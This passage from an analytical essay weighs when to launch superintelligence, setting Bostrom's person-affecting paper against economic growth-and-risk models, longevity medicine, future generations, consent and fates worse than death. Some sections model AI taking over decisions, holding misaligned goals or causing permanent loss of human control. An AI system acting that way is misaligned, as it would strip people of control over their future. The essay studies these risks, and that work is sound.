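| Man of 30 | 0.21% | 26 years | 12% |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 60 years | 2% |

West's selfish 55-year-old should therefore refuse the coin flip and wait about 13 years. Even the selfish 30-year-old would launch more than three decades before the altruist, accepting about six times the risk. Selfish 30-year-olds and selfish 80-year-olds disagree almost as much as selfish people and altruists do.

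*Saying the quiet part out loud* expresses a wish for AGI to arrive at the last possible moment, but nobody knows when that moment will be. By the same calculation, the best date for the 55-year-old is when he is about 68 and can still expect to live for well over a decade. By then, his yearly risk of dying has risen to match what he would gain from another year of safety work.

The post argues that this selfishness is compatible with ordinary morality, since most people value their own lives and their families' far above those of distant or future strangers. It adds that people too old to expect to live until the agreed date could try to build AGI by themselves, but would probably lack the resources. One commenter replied that the timing of AGI should not depend on anyone's life expectancy, and that most decent people would give their lives to save their civilization from extinction.

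Another commenter questioned whether altruists have as much at stake as they think. Even if the first superintelligence shares human values, later generations of AI may drift away from them, as human generations have drifted from their ancestors. In that case making AI safe would only postpone the loss of the future, while billions of people alive today could die because of the delay. This would be a serious problem for altruists if such drift were certain. But if there were even a 10% chance that human values would last, a tenth of an enormous future would still be at stake, which on an impersonal view would be enough to justify a long wait.

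Most people care about others, but especially about their families. Bostrom thinks this has little overall effect, because grandparents who want to wait for their grandchildren's sake balance young people who want to hurry for their parents' sake. Haggstrom objects that this counts only people alive today. Even among the living, caring about family also brings the two sides closer together. A man of 30 has a 0.21% chance of dying within a year, and his father of 70 has a 2.3% chance. If each cares about the other as much as about himself, both should act on the average of about 1.3%. They would then agree that, at a 20% risk from superintelligence, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by at least one percentage point.

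### Longevity medicine without AGI

Delay is harmful because people die of aging in the meantime, so there would be much less reason to hurry if ordinary medicine could slow aging. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that will arrive in five years and cut age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than 10 years does now, because people would die at the full rate for five years and at a tenth of it for the other 45. The reason to hurry would weaken as soon as people were confident that the treatment was coming, even if it didn't exist yet.

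He tests the effect by changing the mortality hazard from the moment AGI becomes available. These are the best pauses under his fuller model and his schedule of fast early progress, if AGI arrives today.

| Hazard during the pause | Discount rate | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 5% | 3% | 7 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Stays at 2.5% | 3% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
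| Falls to 0.07% | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 1.5% | 5.1 years | 15 years | 34 years |

In the last two rows, people already have a life expectancy of 1,400 years without AGI, yet launching it eventually is still their best choice in the model. This is because life after the launch is assumed to be twice as good, and people who discount the future don't want to wait for it. At a discount rate of 3%, the loss from waiting far outweighs the loss from the few remaining deaths. Halving the rate makes the best pause much longer.

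Bostrom thinks mortality is more likely to rise than to fall around the time AGI arrives, because new treatments need long trials, while the dangers from near-AGI systems could come quickly. A rise would be proportionally largest for the young. An extra 0.5% chance of dying each year would more than triple a 30-year-old man's annual risk of death, from 0.21% to 0.71%, but would raise a 70-year-old's by only about a fifth.

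DaystarEld's main complaint was that Bostrom models eight scenarios for safety progress in detail but gives no probability for such a breakthrough. Another commenter defended the paper by pointing to the tables above. DaystarEld replied that the main results still assume the chance of a breakthrough is close to zero, although Bostrom says one could push the best launch date back considerably.

In his reply, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, but gave no numbers. He noted that progress has been slow so far and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people to matter globally. He hoped that AI short of AGI might speed up this progress, and saw that as another reason to pause as late as possible. He added that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favor a much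 slower and more cautious pace.

By a rough calculation, even a small value for the missing probability would matter. With a 20% risk today, 10% safety progress and the rising hazard used earlier, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, which gives people an 85% chance of living to see the end of aging if AI ends it at once. If ordinary medicine could end aging in 10 years, about 91% of people would live to see it, with no risk from AI. Even if the chance of medicine succeeding by then were only about 4%, it would be worth delaying the launch to find out, because launching after 10 years is hardly worse than launching after 8.4.

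If ordinary medicine took more than about 15 years to cure aging, so many people would die in the meantime that launching AI would save more. This comparison assumes that AI cures aging on the day it launches. If its treatments also took 15 years to arrive, ordinary medicine could take up to about 27 years and still save as many people.

DaystarEld is therefore right that the paper needs an estimate here, particularly if AI's treatments would be slow. A high estimate is hard to defend, because no drug has yet extended human life in a trial by slowing aging, and most forecasts of an end to aging in the next few decades already assume help from AI. The most plausible version of this route would use AI systems that are good at biology but well short of AGI, and people could build those without taking most of the risk.

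## Economic models of growth, survival and AI risk

Bostrom counts years of life and then guesses how much better those years would be after the launch of superintelligence. Economists usually imagine a planner who chooses for everyone and cares about how much people consume each year and how long they live. In these models, AI makes the economy grow faster but might kill everyone. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023; journal version 2024), presents the best-known models of this kind.

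### What extra wealth is worth

Jones first asks how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. He chose the 1% only for illustration. The answer depends on the value of a year of life, which he puts at about $250,000 for an average American, or six times their annual consumption. He gets this from the usual figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left.

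It also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists call curvature. (In Bostrom's model, curvature described how quickly extra *years* lose value.) With a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption brings the same benefit. With a curvature of 2, each doubling brings half as much as the one before. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's US average, the benefit from living a year is:

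- **curvature of 1: 6 + ln(c)**
- **curvature of 2: 7 − 1 ÷ c**

Both give 6 today, when c is 1. The first can rise without limit, but the second can never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth.

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive. If running the AI for another year adds 10% to consumption at a 1% risk of extinction, the planner should stop once a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. With a utility curvature of 1, this happens after 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction; with a curvature of 2, it happens after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% chance. If the risk is 2% a year, the threshold falls to five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth six at the start, so the planner should never run the AI.

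Poorer people have more reason to take the risk. With a curvature of 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would want to run the AI for about five years.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In his second model, Jones considers the same choice as in Bostrom's launch-now-or-never model. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and the mortality hazard is 1% a year, so life expectancy is 100 years. A successful launch raises growth to 10% a year and may also halve the hazard, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the break-even risk. Its middle column, for an AI that lengthens lives but leaves growth at 2%, is a new calculation from his formula.

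| Curvature | Faster growth only | Longer lives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

Raising the curvature of utility from about 1 to 3 removes almost all the value of faster growth but hardly affects the value of longer lives. Extra consumption adds little to the welfare of someone who is already well off, but a second century of life is worth nearly as much as the first, apart from discounting. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both concern whether people are alive.

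Even infinite wealth would raise the 4.9% only to 7.1%, so the exact growth rate matters little at a curvature of 2 or more. The assumed growth rate of 10% is optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gave only a one-in-ten chance of such growth in advanced economies in 2050, even if AI progressed rapidly. With 5% growth, the 35% in the table would fall to 17%, but the 29% would fall only to 28%.

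The figures in the last column approach 25% as curvature rises because extra wealth becomes worth almost nothing, which reduces Jones's model to a count of discounted life-years. Bostrom's formula gives that count as 1 ÷ (mortality rate + discount rate). With Jones's effective discount rate of 1%, a life is worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years, without AI and 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.01), or 66.7 years, with it. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 50 ÷ 66.7, or 25%. If a launch brought Bostrom's 1,400-year lives instead of 200-year ones, the break-even risk at a curvature of 2 would be about 50%.

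The economic models treat quality of life more carefully than Bostrom, who assumes that it doubles. When the curvature of utility is 2, greater wealth can raise the value of a year of life by at most a sixth, from 6 to 7. If Bostrom used that limit instead, his break-even risk at a 3% discount rate would fall from 72% to 52%.

However, the limit may be too strict. The economist Philip Trammell points out that unlimited wealth is worth more when there are better things to buy, so new inventions could raise the limit. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues more broadly that a planner who considers only consumption, utility or survival leaves much of a good life unspecified.

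Discounting matters even more than wealth once lives can get longer. Jones also models a planner who gives far more weight to the distant future and counts people not yet born. Without longer lives, this planner is more cautious, and the break-even risk for infinite wealth at a curvature of 2 falls from 7% to 3%. With longer lives, it rises from 30% to 91%, because lower mortality makes the future population larger as well as longer-lived.

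All these cases assume that mortality falls on the day of the launch. In new calculations, a 15-year treatment lag lowers the 29% in the table to 24%, and also reducing the chance of a cure to 80% lowers it to 21%. This drop is smaller than in Bostrom's model at a 3% discount rate, where the same changes halved the break-even risk. One reason is that with a constant mortality rate of 1% a year, 86% of people survive a 15-year wait, whatever their age.

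Longer lives could also be expensive. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (June 2026) models both AI and rising longevity, but not the risk of extinction. In this model, longer lives at first make people worse off, because retirement costs more and savings earn less. This short-run loss is about ten times as large as the gain from AI. The result applies much better to medicine that adds years of retirement than to a treatment that restores youth and lets people keep working.

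### Dangers that come later

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025, also consider AI that becomes dangerous years after it takes over. They divide the path to disaster into four steps:

- p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives
- p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions
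- p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start
- p₄ is the chance that its goals start out well but it cannot correct them when they turn out to be flawed.

**chance of disaster = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]**

If each step has a 50% chance, the result is 19%. Disaster here includes people permanently losing control of their future, so it is broader than catastrophe risk. An AI might ignore people entirely, or pursue a version of human welfare that leaves out something essential, such as oxygen. It might let the side effects of rapid growth build up, or stop working after people come to depend on it.

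The next table gives their results for a 3% discount rate and 30% growth. The last column shows how long extinction, if it were certain, would have to be delayed for the planner to accept the AI anyway.

| Curvature | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42 years after the takeover |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
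| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

The paper's text gives the 0.28% as 0.0028%, which is a slip in converting the decimal to a percentage.

At a curvature of 2, Growiec and Prettner find an acceptable risk thousands of times smaller than the 4.9% that Jones finds for faster growth alone. Most of the gap comes from how they measure consumption. They express it as a multiple of what people need to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount. This figure looks like an annual income in dollars, which would mean that survival costs one dollar a year. People that far above subsistence would gain almost nothing from more wealth. At a curvature of 1.5, a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If survival cost $1,000 a year, the acceptable risk would be about 9% at a curvature of 1.5 and 1% at a curvature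 of 2.

The AI in their model also does not lengthen lives, so we can learn little from these low figures about a gamble on ending aging. They warn that economists estimate curvature from ordinary choices about spending and saving, and that nobody knows whether those estimates describe attitudes to extinction.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. If one had only a 50% chance of killing everyone, a planner who accepts a 4.9% risk of extinction could accept a 9.8% chance of misalignment.

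### Adding the option to wait

Jones notes that his models leave out safety research and the option to delay. Tom Houlden added both to the first model in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He also let the economy grow by 2% a year without AI, which makes the gamble less attractive. With a curvature close to 1, this cut the best time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. With a curvature of 2, the planner would no longer run it at all.

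Houlden then tested a six-month pause that lowers the AI's yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming that the AI brings 30% growth. The pause was worthwhile only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. At best, it raised the value of the future by about 3%. In other cases, the harm from delaying growth outweighed the benefit of the extra safety.

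He also calculated the best length for a pause and found it to be 5 years in one case, 13 in another and zero in many others. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind these results and said that a pause is best in some of the cases where he had found none. In his model, a pause delays only wealth, because AI doesn't lengthen anyone's life.

A new calculation adds the option of waiting to Jones's second model, with a curvature of 2 and a launch that halves mortality. If the catastrophe risk is 20% today and falls by 10% of its value each year, launching now is better than never launching, because 20% is below the break-even risk of 29%. But the best choice is to wait about 13 years, until the risk is down to 5%, which raises the expected value by about 11%. Waiting loses little in this model because few people die each year and life is already worth six-sevenths of what unlimited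 wealth could make it.

Gan's central question in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) is how fast safety research can reduce the risk. He models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Using judgments from the AI Futures Project, he assumes this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. In the model, a regulator wants to cap the risk in any month at about 1% while delaying progress by no more than a year.

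Without more safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If all of a company's computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, so both promises can hold only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. One plan is to work only on safety first and then develop the AI at the original speed. At the lowest productivity at which this plan works, the chance of losing control falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

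Gan does not count the people who die of ordinary causes during the delay. If the delay also postponed treatments for aging by a year, about 0.75% of people would die before getting them. Even if loss of control had only a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, cutting its probability from 75% to 8% would lower the risk of everyone dying by 6.7 percentage points, about nine times the loss from the delay. His figures therefore support a year's delay on a selfish view too, provided that safety research is that productive.

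### Paying to reduce the risk

Besides delaying AI, people can spend money to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much they should spend. He compares the problem with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per capita.

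How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In his main case, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of money could remove more than half. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is tiny or the spending barely reduces it.

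The best amount to spend on reducing AI risk is 16.9% of GDP a year if the danger is 5 years away and 10.2% if it is 20 years away. The longer horizon more than doubles total spending, from about 0.85 to 2 years' worth of GDP, and leaves less risk at the end.

People may spend too little on preventing extinction even if they take the risk seriously. In the model of *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the prospect of extinction makes people discount the future, just as the prospect of their own death does. Acknowledging the risk therefore weakens their incentive to reduce it.

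When Jones raises the value of a life from $10 million to $15 million, partly to allow for longer lives, the best amount to spend on safety rises from 15.8% to 20.2% of GDP a year. So although a cure for aging raises the break-even risk, it also increases the expected loss from each percentage point of risk, which gives people more reason to pay for safety first.

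## What a count of life-years leaves out

Most of the results so far apply to someone who cares only about how long and how well living people will live, and few people are like that. Bostrom himself argued for almost the opposite policy in 2003, when he counted people who do not exist yet.

### Counting future people

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The group of galaxies around ours has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them means that more than ten trillion people never get to live.

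Bostrom concludes from this that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes about a billionth of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent ruin, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, so a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. On the person-affecting view, a one-year delay had to lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points when the risk was 20%.

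Bostrom made the case for speed in the same paper. If nobody now alive will live to see space colonized, then on a person-affecting view extinction takes about 40 years from each living person, which is a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But he thought it unwise to put the chance of a breakthrough such as a cure for aging within present lifetimes below 1%. People who hold the person-affecting view must then weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of extinction, and he expected them to favor speed. His 2026 paper is less of a reversal than it seems, because it quantifies that same trade-off.

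There are many positions in between. *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, asks whether preventing extinction is like saving 8 billion lives, 80 billion or 625 quadrillion. The next table applies the earlier one-more-year rule to each answer. These new calculations assume a risk of 20% today and safety progress of 10% a year, and they treat a life that never begins as equal to a life cut short.

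| Lives that extinction would cost | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive today) | 0.6 points | 8 years |
| 80 billion (the next ten generations) | 0.06 points | 31 years |
| 625 quadrillion (everyone who might ever be born) | Less than a hundred-millionth of a point | About 180 years |

Increasing the number of future lives from 80 billion to 625 quadrillion, or almost eight million times as many, makes the best wait only about six times as long. Each extra year of waiting removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so even when the stakes are enormous, there is soon little to gain from waiting longer.

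A person can also value living people far more than future people and still favor a long wait. Someone who cares a millionth as much about each of the 625 quadrillion possible future people as about a living person should accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by just 0.008 percentage points.

### Other dangers during the wait

A wait of 180 years makes sense only if nothing else is likely to destroy humanity in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the dangers using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and other existing threats add only about 0.003% a year to the risk. Future technologies are much more dangerous. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other new inventions total about 8% this century, compared with 10% for AI.

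A superintelligence that shared human goals could protect people from these inventions, which is a reason to build it first. Humanity would then face one dangerous transition instead of several. But hurrying leaves less time to make the AI safe.

McAleese guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk, and that each year of safety research removes about one percentage point. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% comes to about 0.08% a year, so a year's delay would remove about 12 times as much risk as it added. He concludes that delay may well reduce the total danger, but that waiting hundreds of years would probably be a mistake. The one-point figure is a guess, and the danger from new inventions may come in bursts.

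Adding these dangers to the last row of the table cuts the best wait from about 180 years to about 30. In this case, counting every possible descendant and counting only the living therefore give best waits about 22 years apart, far less than 10 million.

The gap is wider if the risk starts at 50% and falls by one point a year, as McAleese supposes. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should then wait the full 50 years, despite about a 4% chance that something else destroys humanity first. If only people alive today count, the best time to launch is after about 18 years, when the risk has fallen to 32%.

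Bostrom points out on LessWrong that a large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could be devastating for people now alive even if humanity later recovered. Such disasters should be counted in the mortality hazard, which would shorten the optimal wait for superintelligence on the person-affecting view too.

### Does the premise decide the answer?

The sharpest dispute about the 2026 paper was over its decision to count only existing people. One LessWrong critic argued that this "trivially overdetermines the answer". The critic reasoned that if humanity may gamble any amount on immortality for the living, and only AI can provide it, then humanity should gamble everything on AI, and called the paper's calculations "fancy dress-up work".

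This is a fair description of the launch-now-or-never model, but not of the models that allow waiting. The same premise makes high risks tolerable in those models, but with real death rates and safety progress of 10%, the best choice is still to wait about 8 years at a 20% risk and about 15 years at a 50% risk.

The critic's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that an earlier generation that reasoned this way would have risked humanity's future for a very slim hope of immortality. Suppose people centuries ago had believed an elixir had a 1% chance of giving them 1,400-year lives. Their average remaining life would have risen from, say, 40 years to almost 54. By this reasoning, if they didn't discount future years, they should have accepted a 25% risk of ending the human race to try it, which nobody born since would think reasonable.

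Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He says it may be one part of a more plausible mixed view, or one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where each moral theory gets seats according to how credible it is. He thinks it is useful to work out what each view implies before combining them, and notes that his earlier papers did this for the impersonal view.

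Haggstrom accepts the method but complains that Bostrom often drops the condition, for example when he compares superintelligence to risky surgery without qualification. Bostrom does state his person-affecting stance in the abstract, one sentence after the surgery comparison. Haggstrom calls this statement a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis while leaving the other half for later.

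Philosophers often work out one view at a time, as Bostrom does, but his practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from only one group in the parliament. A compromise could mean a longer wait. If launching today carried a 20% risk of extinction and that risk fell by 10% a year, waiting 18 years would cut it to 3%. People now living would have about the same 80% chance of being alive after the launch as if it happened today. Their delegates would prefer to wait 8 years, but they would lose nothing by accepting 18 instead of an immediate launch.

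Bostrom also argues that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible people equally. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on comforts for current voters, and leave large debts for their successors. Another commenter added that birth rates are falling and that people keep burning fossil fuels. They also quoted a study by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people asked "in the most straightforward and unqualified way" do not consider extinction uniquely bad.

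The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The critic thought almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. On a strict person-affecting view, the only loss would be the effects on people already alive. The evidence about budgets and birth rates shows that people give future generations a low weight, but by the calculation above, even a very low weight is enough to justify waiting much longer.

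### What people want besides more years

Jan Kulveit, one of the paper's critics, objected that a count of quality-adjusted years leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and for a world they can understand. This objection applies even on a person-affecting view, without counting future people, because if living people want humanity to continue, extinction frustrates their wishes.

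Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and referred back to his argument that family ties roughly balance out. He expects AI to make the world easier to understand, by explaining it and perhaps by improving people's minds, and notes that people already don't understand how most of their devices work. The wish for the world not to end is the preference most likely to change his results, but he said only that it would need an analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he had set aside.

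The commenter who tested giving up 10% of life expectancy also tested giving up half, for the sake of future generations. This delayed every launch date in the undiscounted results by at least 28 years, and people who put today's risk at 20% could still expect more than 550 years of life.

The average makes this sound less painful than it would be. At a 20% risk and 10% progress, giving up half means waiting about 38 years. At the model's death rates, 61% of people would die before the launch, and the expected 550 years would go entirely to the other 39%.

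Some people may not want the extra centuries. A LessWrong commenter argued that only a scattered minority would eagerly accept a lifespan of 200 or 1,000 years, because governments would give the goal some priority if more people wanted it. Another thought that many people, religious or not, see the pursuit of immortality as hubris, as in the stories of Prometheus and Frankenstein. Neither cited a survey, and low government priority is weak evidence of low demand, because people rarely campaign for things they think are impossible.

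Averages are a poor way to deal with this disagreement. Suppose one person in ten values a longer life, and the extra years are worth nothing to the other nine. If we count only the years that people value, the average still rises from 40 to 176, so the break-even risk without discounting is 77%. At a 3% discount rate, it is 7%. In both cases, nine people in ten would bear the risk for extra years they do not want.

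Opinion polls on extinction have instead asked what people fear. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to "list three things that you think would be most likely to lead to" human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and 37% for pandemics. An open question like this shows which dangers come to mind first, so someone who lists three others might still refuse a 1% risk from AI.

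In an older US poll by YouGov, 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the possible end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group has more years to lose, but they also think extinction is more likely. Among them, 30% considered it at least somewhat likely within a decade, compared with 13% of the older group.

None of these figures measures what risk people would accept for a cure for aging. The closest evidence is the informal poll of one blogger's readers, most of whom refused even a 1% risk. A proper survey would describe the cure, state its chance of success and the treatment lag, and vary the risk between respondents.

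### Who may decide for everyone

Even if most people would gain from a launch, it would not follow that a company may take the risk for them. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Haggstrom imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, but Haggstrom observes that the heads of AI companies have asked almost nobody.

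Medical ethics lets each patient refuse treatment, but Haggstrom does not think this rule can work for a whole society, because a single objector could stop any large project. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

Voters would also have to know what they were agreeing to. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development, and puts his own at 2%. Haggstrom warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

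The same warning applies to the break-even risk, which is a limit for the whole transition to superintelligence. At a 3% discount rate the limit was 44%, and 30 releases with a 1.9% risk each would together reach it. A developer could truthfully describe each of those releases as fairly safe.

Consent matters even more because the people who decide may gain the most. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder warns that selfish actors who value their own survival have reason to accept riskier gambles than is best for humanity. A developer who also expected wealth and power from a successful launch would have another reason to do so.

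But banning superintelligence also means deciding for others. A patient with a year to live might gladly accept a 20% risk, and a government that forbids the launch takes away that patient's only chance. Supporters of a fast launch can compare this to holding a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation. Opponents can answer that the disease kills the patient, not the ban, and that nobody has a right to a treatment that endangers everyone else.

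The second position seems stronger the more dangerous the launch is. People may take an experimental drug because it risks only their own lives, but their wish to live doesn't entitle them to impose a 20% risk of death on their neighbors' children. If the risk were one in a million, the comparison with the surgeon would be much more convincing. A launch would still be expected to kill about 8,000 people, but if the cure worked at once, a year's delay would mean around 62 million more deaths.

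Requiring a majority for a launch is therefore reasonable while the risk is high, but it predictably disadvantages the old and the sick. At a 20% risk and 10% progress, most people gain by waiting and would outvote them. The dying would also lose whenever voters failed to agree. A fairer procedure would repeat the vote at regular intervals, as safety research changes the odds, so that nobody dies because of a refusal that voters no longer support. Children, who have the most years at stake, would still have no vote.

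### Outcomes worse than death

The break-even calculation treats extinction as the worst possible outcome. A LessWrong commenter objected that AI could also leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. The commenter thought this especially likely if powerful people make AI obey them and use it to dominate everyone else forever.

Adding such an outcome to the launch-now-or-never model takes one more term. Let w be the chance of permanent misery, and let k be how bad a year of it is, where 1 means as bad as an ordinary year is good. If the misery lasts as long as the good life would have, then:

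**break-even risk = 1 − (value of life without AI ÷ value after a good launch) − w × (1 + k)**

The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction for a few values.

| Chance of permanent misery | How bad each year is | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97% | 44% |
| 1% | As bad as an ordinary year is good | 95% | 42% |
| 1% | 10 times as bad | 86% | 33% |
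| 1% | 100 times as bad | Never launch | Never launch |
| 10% | As bad as an ordinary year is good | 77% | 24% |
| 10% | 10 times as bad | Never launch | Never launch |

Longer lives do not change the result in the cases marked "never launch", because the technology that extends a good life would extend a terrible one too. Even if success brought a million years of ordinary life, a 1% chance of an equally long life of misery, 100 times as bad as ordinary life is good, would outweigh it.

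The result then depends on how bad the servitude would be. One LessWrong commenter argued that machines better than humans at every task would remove the economic reason for forced labor. The powerful would then mistreat others only if they were cruel, the commenter wrote, and merely selfish people might share their wealth because it would cost them so little. The commenter also thought that living under a ruler who gave everyone eternal luxury and brainwashed them into gratitude would be better than a world with death. If life under such a ruler were half as good as an ordinary life today, a 10% chance of it would lower the undiscounted break-even risk only from 97% to 92%.

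Others answered that powerful people have often enjoyed dominance for its own sake, and that if people had unlimited control over billions of others, some of them would be sadists. One pointed to how humans treat animals. These arguments make terrible outcomes credible, but nobody has a good way to estimate their probability.

One commenter read Bostrom's paper as deliberately excluding fates worse than death, as part of the "arcane" considerations it sets aside. As another commenter argued, that exclusion is hard to justify because such fates already occur, and medicine able to cure every disease could also keep a victim alive indefinitely.

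Safety research may not reduce this danger as fast as it reduces the risk of extinction. Research that makes AI more obedient lowers the chance that it kills everyone but does nothing to restrain the people who give it orders. Waiting would reduce this danger only if people also used the time to limit how much power a company or government could gain from the AI. Refusing to launch would not remove the danger, since a less scrupulous developer might go ahead. The formula should therefore include only the difference between the chance of this outcome with a launch and the chance without one.

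### Who would get the treatments

A milder form of the same worry is that AI could end aging for some people and leave the rest to die. The LessWrong commenter who suggested that only billionaires might benefit listed several ways this could happen, including high prices, capture by elites and the exclusion of whole countries. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and the break-even risk would be around 0.001%.

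Using the average is a problem even in less extreme cases. Suppose 40% of people would get the treatment. Without discounting, average remaining life after a successful launch would be 584 years, which gives a break-even risk of 93%. But the other 60% would gain no extra years, so they should accept no risk unless the launch improved their lives in some other way. A majority would therefore vote against the launch even if its risk were far below 93%.

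Access might also come late instead of never, since prices tend to fall and governments would save money by preventing the diseases of old age. For people who have to wait, this is like a longer treatment lag. With an 80% chance of a cure and a 3% discount rate, waiting 35 years instead of 15 lowers the break-even risk from 22% to about 8%. Without discounting, the break-even risk falls only from 95% to 92%.

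Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch. This argument is much weaker if the poor would get the treatments last, because they would share the risk of extinction equally from the first day, and many would die before the benefits reached them.
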